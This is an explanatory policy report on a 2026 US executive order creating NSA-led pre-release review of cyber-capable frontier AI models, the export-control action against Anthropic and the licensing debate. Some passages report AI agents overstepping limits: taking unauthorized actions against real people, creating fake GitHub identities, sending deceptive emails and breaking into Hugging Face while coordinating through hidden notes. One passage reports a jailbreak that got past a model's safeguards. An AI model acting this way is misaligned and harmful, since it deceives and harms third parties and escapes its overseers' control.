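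The order has a single criterion, cyber capability above a threshold, so it could cover different models than the framework does. Suppose the NSA sets the threshold at about the level of the first Mythos, and a year later, when the leading models are far more capable, a small company builds a closed model that reaches it. The order would cover that model, but the framework probably would not, because the model would not be state of the art. A record-breaking biology model with modest hacking skills might meet the framework's description but fall below the order's threshold. Officials may intend the framework's wording as a rough guide to who should get in touch and the benchmark as the actual test, which would reconcile the two, but nobody has confirmed this.

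### The 30 days

Under section 3(b)(ii) of the order, the government gets access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service describes this window correctly, but many other accounts do not. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that labs have up to 30 days to submit models before their public release, and Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) described 30 days of access "prior to publication".

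If a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and security firms on October 1, the government's access could begin on September 1. If the banks and security firms then have the model for six weeks before its public release, the public gets it in mid-November, about ten weeks after officials first saw it. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the banks and security firms' early access. It also sets no minimum for the government's, so the company could offer the government a week. The word "other" implies that the order counts the government as a trusted partner.

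Losing a covered model would be dangerous, so the order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The framework reportedly keeps models in high-security environments and logs in detail who opens them. This caution is reasonable because such tests can go wrong. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations while the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating them. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards.

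Axios also reported a rule that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the window, but the wording does not make clear whether this means government employees or the developer's. Nolan took it to mean the developer's, in which case a company would have to restrict its own use of its best model for up to a month, a much heavier burden than showing it to officials. The rest of the passage is about secure storage and logs, so the phrase may only mean that few people can handle the copy under review.

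The order doesn't say what officials should do with the model during the window, what standard it must meet, or what happens if they find something alarming. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that the framework should set clear expectations for how companies act on the findings before passing the model on. He also argued for a longer window, because outside evaluators who work with AI companies have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they get.

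David Sacks, whose objections helped cut the window from 90 days, sees its short length as the design's main advantage. He wrote on X that it lets AI labs comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense. He is probably right if officials can test the model while the company finishes its own preparations. But the short window gives them little time to notice anything their benchmark wasn't built to find.

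### Trusted partners and release

Section 3(b)(iii) lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". These partners get early access to a covered model, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A bank or a software company can use that time to find and fix flaws in its own software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for whose decision prevails if the developer and the government disagree.

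The framework may not settle these points either. In early August it was unclear who the partners would be or whether any foreign government could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Mythos before most of the world could use it, did not respond.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gives the best idea of how partners might be selected, although it came out before officials had finished the framework. In late June OpenAI limited the model to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the ...", the company said (Fortune, 2026). A source told Axios that the partners had to be "government-approved" (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The order's word "collaborate" could describe either telling officials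 who the partners are or needing their approval.

The developer then releases the model to everyone. Section 3 doesn't require the government to approve the release, and reported accounts of the framework don't describe an approval either.

The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an advanced model causes harm before its release. This gap became prominent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. Congress hasn't passed a law on reporting such incidents, and Axios notes that existing state laws don't cover the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's AI Act does require the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

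### What is classified and what is only withheld

The order classifies the benchmarking process. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios, and the government shares it only with the developers and researchers it chooses. The framework is unclassified, but the White House has decided not to publish it, and the order doesn't require publication. An official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" every unclassified document, which doesn't explain why it is withholding this one. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

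There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A published list of tasks would show rival governments which attack methods the NSA considers most dangerous, and possibly which ones it knows about. A developer could also train a model on the published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then no longer measure what the model could do in new situations. AI researchers call this contamination. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but the company worried that the model had learned some of the answers in training, so it built a private version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. A secret threshold is also harder to game, because a developer can't tune a model to score just below it.

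Tech Policy Press argues the opposite by comparing the order with other kinds of safety review. When the government evaluates drugs, vehicles or environmental permits, it uses some combination of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. The comparison is fair, though a drug trial is still useful when the manufacturer knows how it works, and a test of an AI model may not be. The government could publish the categories of skill it tests and the reasoning behind the threshold without releasing the tasks. Brianna Rosen of IAPS wrote just after the signing that the balance between openness, congressional oversight and national security would be important to confidence in the review.

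The arguments for keeping a benchmark secret don't apply well to the framework. From what people have described, it covers who may submit a model, how officials store it and what they may do with it. Some details, such as the location of a secure facility, could help a thief, but the government could black those out. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the document "baffling", and wrote that the country can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

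People with very different views on regulation share his objection. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." She also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who fears a result "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. By September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

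Stan's title identifies the most practical problem. A company that attended the August meeting has some idea of how to prepare a model for review, while rivals that weren't invited have to guess. The White House says it is talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But those three commented on the draft before the deadline, and most smaller developers didn't get that chance.

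### CAISI's tests and the NSA's new role

CAISI was the government's main tester of AI models until June. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the three agreements that followed in May 2026 as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Meta still hadn't signed one in late June, when the White House pressed it to do so, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

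By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Insurance Journal, 2026). Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards. A model with the usual safeguards refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester can't easily tell whether it is able to write an exploit. The agreements cover national security risks in general and allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

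The order doesn't cancel any of this, but it gives the decisions to the NSA. CAISI can take part only indirectly, through the Commerce Department's advisory role or as one of several offices involved in a review. Axios' sources said various officials, rather than a single agency, would handle each review.

In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, according to press reports that Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed evaluation could show a criminal which model to use and for what. But CAISI's publications also gave outsiders one of their few ways to compare the government's view of a model with the developer's.

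The NSA, which decides which models are covered, wants to use those models as well as test them. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August at an event in Maryland. Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things, such as using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or using one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba said the agency was having many conversations with frontier companies but did not name them, and his remarks didn't establish that companies had begun to submit models under the framework. The NSA's interest in using the models gives it some reason to prefer a low threshold, since more covered models would mean more invitations to early access.

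### Which models have gone through it?

The government gave several models some form of review before officials finished the framework. The first three cases below come from Forlini, and OpenAI's Astra came later.

| Model | Developer | Government involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | Export controls in June, then joint work on security before the models returned |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Limited preview in late June at the government's request; wide release on July 9 |
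| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google | Early access, which Google disclosed on July 21 |
| Astra | OpenAI | Voluntary review before release, which OpenAI's chief executive confirmed on September 2 |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company made "many changes" during its talks with the government over GPT-5.6, but he gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). In an interview quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), he called the talks "our first time through it." So the company treated the summer's talks as an early run of the order's process, even though the framework did not exist yet.

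OpenAI's Astra model is the clear case since August. Early that month, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and would slow its development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. "Critical" is the top level on OpenAI's own scale and means roughly that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

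Altman then confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the government had asked for no changes. Neither statement shows how long officials had the model or whether the NSA's director designated it as covered. Given OpenAI's own rating, Astra is unlikely to fall below a threshold meant to catch dangerous hacking skills.

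The delays that OpenAI has explained came from its own rules. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, held back larger training runs for longer, and at first gave only a small group of testers the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It doesn't mention the government's review in this account. Officials may have helped in private, but the public evidence doesn't show that the review made Astra safer.

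Other models the government has reviewed are harder to identify, because nobody has to announce a review. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model, released on November 9. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organizations doing security or biomedical work apply to Anthropic for Mythos. This arrangement resembles the order's system of trusted partners, but a company can run such a program without the government's help, and Anthropic did so before the order existed.

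### What the review can miss

Only cyber capability counts toward the order's threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were poor at hacking. Bearman wants the definition to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that can do AI research on their own. One advantage of the narrow focus is that testers can check fairly safely whether an exploit works, but they can't make a pathogen to check a recipe. CAISI's broader agreements cover some of the risks the order leaves out. The framework's phrase "national security risks" might cover more, but developers can't know because the phrase is undefined.

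Joe O'Brien, also of IAPS, identifies a different gap, which concerns internal use. AI companies use their most capable models themselves, often long before release, and may never release some of them. The order allows developers to ask about any model under development, but it counts the access window back from a planned release to trusted partners, and a model that stays inside the company has no such date. Officials also prefer to review nearly finished models, which makes the problem worse because the review then comes at the end of the period when only the company can see what the model does.

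A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers later traced the break-in to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, as Nolan reports from their conference talk. The agents then shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

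Under the order, the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a given model has crossed it, two jobs that many safety systems separate. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that this weakens the framework's credibility because no outside body with technical expertise can catch errors. A benchmark can overstate a model's ability if the model solves tasks by recognizing them, or understate it if testers give the model poor tools.

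The order provides no appeal, so the developer has no obvious way to correct a mistake. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, wrote on X: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." His point applies best to models already on the market, which the NSA can test as a customer would. To test an unreleased model, the NSA normally needs the developer's help. The order attaches no duty or penalty to the label, though customers and other agencies might still care about it.

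The Federation proposes that federally funded research and development centers assess the models, with cleared federal officials still making the final decision. FedRAMP uses a similar arrangement for cloud services. These centers are nonprofit organizations that do technical work for government agencies under long-term contracts. The Federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. The centers already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would test.

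The assessors would still depend on the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. A center that relied on the department's contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. But it could still catch technical errors, which is mainly what the Federation wants, and it would be more independent than the NSA checking its own work. The extra step would use up some of the 30 days. Bearman goes further and suggests standards under which qualified outside evaluators could test models too, because government testers alone may not keep up with new releases.

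The Federation wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. This would be easier to adopt because officials could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the benchmark. A rural hospital or regional bank could then see whether it qualified for early access and, if not, what it would have to change.

### The open-weight exemption

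The order refers to "AI models" in general and doesn't exempt open-weight ones. The exemption comes from the framework, which reportedly also says that it doesn't restrict open models once their developers have released them. Nvidia staff attended the August meeting. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models. According to Axios, he had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, though that doesn't show that he obtained the exemption.

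The obvious objection is that nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the only time to stop a dangerous one is before its release.

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Nolan describes recent Chinese releases as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". If, for illustration, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months in cybersecurity, one with roughly the skills that Mythos had in April would arrive around October. Anyone could run it and remove any safeguards. The review of closed models would then give defenders a head start of about six months at most, and some of that would pass during the access window and the trusted partners' early use.

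The administration has a reasonable case for the exemption. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are unlikely to send unreleased models to the NSA. If only American developers submitted theirs, the review would burden them without covering the models that worry the government most. In August, Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted people around the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Delays and official suspicion would make that harder. The government can also download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission, as American testers did with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

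A gap of that kind would also support the exemption. As long as open models trail closed ones by some months, officials have probably already seen similar abilities in a closed model, and software companies have had time to patch some of the flaws that model found. The argument would fail if a developer released an open-weight model at the frontier, because the framework would then exempt the riskiest release. Limiting the exemption to models clearly weaker than those already reviewed would avoid this problem, but officials would need to check a model before release to know whether it qualified, and the exemption rules out that check.

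Nolan reports that some open-weight developers worry the exemption will lead customers to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and are unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Section 3(b) of the order would let them, since it is open to any developer who wants an answer about a model. Officials could remove the uncertainty by saying that open-weight developers may request a review but don't need one.

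## Is participation voluntary in practice?

Participation is formally voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the drafters wrote the clause to respond to criticism that the review was disguised licensing.

The clause does little to limit the administration, though. As Just Security points out, the administration couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a statute. The clause also covers only section 3, so officials can still ask a company for a favor, decide which companies to buy from, or use the powers under other laws that section 5(a) of the order preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

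### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The company had already spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

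Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. When prompted this way, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it is unlikely to have reported the jailbreak maliciously.

An official told Axios that the administration first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks similarly said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's public statements on the episode don't mention such a request.

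At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs an export license. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply, according to the Miami Herald.

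Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to act, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a lawsuit over the letter. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, as Reuters reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said he gave no specifics. The official who spoke to Axios gave a somewhat different reason, that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. By that account, the letter was meant to give the government time to do this, and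 better safeguards on Fable would not have been enough to end the lockdown.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave foreign spies nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic was judging its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

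The government didn't publish an assessment that could settle this. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evaluations behind his decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

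Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), discussed the letter at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House about Fable. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing center. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and its new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

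### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick first eased the license requirement on June 26, when he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex to his letter listed the partners. Fable remained under the requirement, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

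The only change Anthropic had made to the product was to add a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three promises the company had also made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more detailed. Anthropic offers designated agencies expanded pre-release access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help them test and computing power for their research. It also agreed to join the vulnerability clearinghouse.

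The order invites companies to do these things voluntarily. Anthropic had favored the order and described them partly as a continuation of nearly two years of work with government testers, so it might well have agreed to most of them without the letter. But Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the commitments' specific terms are secret and that Lutnick promised no notice, hearing or appeal before reimposing the requirement. Anthropic can therefore no longer safely refuse early access.

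### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

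The department has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but lawyers were surprised to see one used to control access to an AI model.

Suppose an engineer in Toronto sends a question to Fable, which runs on a server in the United States. The engineer receives a few paragraphs of text, but not the model's weights or source code. For the letter to be lawful as written, this exchange has to count as exporting the model, or at least as "releasing" its technology to a foreigner.

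BIS had long taken the opposite view of similar services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

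The department could argue that access amounts to release because it lets a rival distill the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, tests this argument against the rules for ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, which is translated into object code for computers to run. A skilled person can sometimes work backward from object code to source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner object code inside the United States as an export. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release.

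Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer might contain such information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter names the models and covers all use of them, including a Canadian's request for help with a contract. It doesn't identify any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they would help someone make.

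The letter's geographic reach is also odd, because the second legal ground concerns particular countries, but the license requirement applied to foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, although it accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

The letter had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out that enforcing this part could have kept some of the people needed to fix the problem away from the models. The diffusion rule would have given the department a clearer basis for controlling weights, though it didn't cover remote use, and Trump's officials had announced its repeal a year earlier.

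Rozenshtein still considers the letter's legal framework "facially plausible", and a court might have deferred to the government on national security. But Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the government wanted Fable off the market altogether and used export controls when Anthropic refused (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). If he is right, officials used export law, which normally restricts only foreigners' access, to take a product away from Americans. This worked only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that verified its users' nationality could respond to a similar letter by cutting off only foreigners, which would protect its American business but not its sales abroad.

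### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The American company Legion LegalTech was building Fable into software that drafts and manages legal cases. It lost access under the restriction because it employs developers who work remotely from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to vacate the order.

Legion argued that the department had exceeded the 2018 act and that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. That protection comes from a sanctions law that Lutnick had not invoked, so this was probably Legion's weaker argument.

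A challenge by Legion would also have been harder to win because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies. The company would probably have had to show that the department had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it had explained its decision badly.

The court never ruled on any of this, so the department can rely on the same reading of the law again. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A developer that receives a similar letter will have good reason to negotiate, since Anthropic got its models back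 in 18 days and a lawsuit can easily take longer.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready while Fable was still unavailable. On June 24, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would first release the model to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to The Information. Altman discussed the model that day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios.

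The preview began on June 26, the same day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return. Altman announced it on X as "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers with the government, which gave feedback on them. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration had cleared a broad release by July 8. OpenAI released the model publicly the next day.

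No letter compelled OpenAI to do this, and the company describes its cooperation as voluntary. But *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) objects to this kind of government access process as a "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. OpenAI accepted the limits because it believed they were "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests the company expected that refusing would delay the public release longer than the preview would.

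The episode also makes spite alone a less likely explanation for the government's action against Anthropic, and makes the June events look more like a policy. Some observers suspected a vendetta because the Pentagon had been fighting the company since the winter and the administration reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable skills. But two weeks after the letter, officials also held back GPT-5.6, a model from Anthropic's main competitor. Axios' source said they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

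### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* that the vetting of advanced models is clearly "not voluntary at all". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes much the same argument from the left. It warns that a president could use the system to favor friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election.

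Smith is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks officials were right to act on what they knew about Fable, and that frontier models need assessment before release. He objects to "regulation without transparent or complete rules", under which businesses can't plan, but he doesn't call it licensing.

These critics all describe pressure from outside the order, and export law is the best-documented source of it. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that the industry was now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if its developer ignored the order's pathway. This is the critics' strongest evidence because the official in charge of export controls was speaking on the record and tied those controls directly to the voluntary process. Kessler also said that is-informed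 letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications do, so he can act quickly.

Government purchasing could work in a similar way. RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) argues that leading AI companies have so many federal contracts that opting out may not be a reasonable choice. The Pentagon showed that officials will use their buying power against a company when it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but that dispute was about what the military could do with the models, not whether the government could see them before release. In the spring, some officials wanted to make review a condition of contracts, but there is no public evidence that any agency has done so since.

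Private customers might also come to expect participation. The law firm Ropes & Gray predicted this before the June 12 letter, arguing that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care once most of an industry joins. A company that stays out can then look careless beside its competitors. Fable's disappearance gave buyers a more practical reason to care whether a developer participates. Smith says foreign customers won't buy American services without confidence in continued supply, and Spencer Fane advises companies to have AI vendors state that their models face no pending or threatened export action. A developer on good terms with Washington can make that statement more comfortably. So far, though, this pressure is mostly a prediction by lawyers and executives, none of whom names a customer that turned down a model because its developer had skipped the review.

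### The reply

The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to participate and gives the government no authority to delay or block a release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* therefore describes the consequences of refusing as commercial and reputational rather than legal. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so for them the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. Meta took longer to sign an agreement, and there is no evidence that the White House punished it for the delay.

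The department also did not act against Anthropic for skipping the order's review. The voluntary framework didn't exist until August, and Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before launch. Anthropic refused a later request about a particular model and a particular jailbreak. This rebuts the claim that the letter enforced section 3, but it also means that cooperating before a release doesn't protect a developer afterward.

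Lutnick withdrew the letter in less than three weeks, sooner than a determined licensing authority might have, but he did so in return for commitments and kept the power to reimpose it. In September he told Axios that the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

Defenders can also say that the companies wanted a process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process", and Smith wants the government to have better tools. But none of them asked for the process they got in June. Amodei wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic called for a transparent process set out in statute. These statements show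 that the companies accept some oversight, but not that they were free to refuse it.

The word "licensing" accurately describes some of this record. From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic needed a license to let foreigners use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and could have faced criminal penalties for doing so without one. GPT-5.6 went through something close to preclearance. OpenAI consented to this when it could see what had happened to a competitor that refused.

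The record doesn't support the broader claim that every new frontier model needs the government's permission. No rule requires a developer to ask, and most developers have never received an is-informed letter about a model. Thierer's "not voluntary at all" therefore overstates the situation of the industry as a whole, but Ball's "informal" licensing fairly describes what the few companies with Mythos-level models faced that June. Such a company can still lawfully decline the review and release its model without telling anyone. It would be relying on Kessler not having meant what he told Congress, or on a court rejecting his reading of export law before lost sales forced it to settle.

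## How does the order compare with earlier federal frameworks?

Between 2019 and 2023 the federal government produced seven general frameworks for AI. Only one, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, placed a legal duty on developers because of the models they built. It made them report on their training plans and safety tests. Trump's 2026 order has no such duty, but it offers officials the chance to test an unreleased model themselves, which Biden's order didn't provide for.

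### Trump's first term

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), in February 2019. It deals with what the government spends and owns, and puts no duties on developers. Agencies had to make AI research a budget priority, look for federal data they could open to researchers, and consider AI in their fellowship programs. The order defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which excludes what companies do with their own money.

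The older order already contains several themes of the 2026 order, including American leadership, fewer barriers and the protection of AI technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It is more practical about protection, giving the national security adviser 120 days to deliver an action plan. The 2026 order makes protection from theft an aim but doesn't assign the work to anyone.

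The 2019 order also directed the budget office to advise agencies on regulating AI in the private sector. The advice was due in August 2019 and came out in November 2020. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, budget director Russell Vought (2020) told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". An agency had to identify a specific problem before writing a rule, and compare the AI system with whatever it would replace. For example, the rules should presumably allow driverless trucks that sometimes crash if they crash less often than human drivers. Vought also told agencies to consider waivers, pilot programs and voluntary standards as alternatives to new rules.

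Vought added that agencies could in some circumstances use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws". Trump's campaign against state AI laws therefore has roots in his first term.

The guidance concentrates on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do one specialized task, such as reading X-rays. This suited the way the US government regulates, because an agency that already oversees medical devices can oversee the AI inside them. The guidance is a poor fit for a model like Mythos, which was not built for a particular industry, because no federal regulator covered general-purpose models as a sector.

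Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the document reasoned and nuanced but raised "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation. The document had little effect in practice. Agencies with regulatory powers had to publish plans for following it by May 2021, when Biden was already president. Stanford researchers found in late 2022 that nearly nine in ten of the agencies they examined had not done so.

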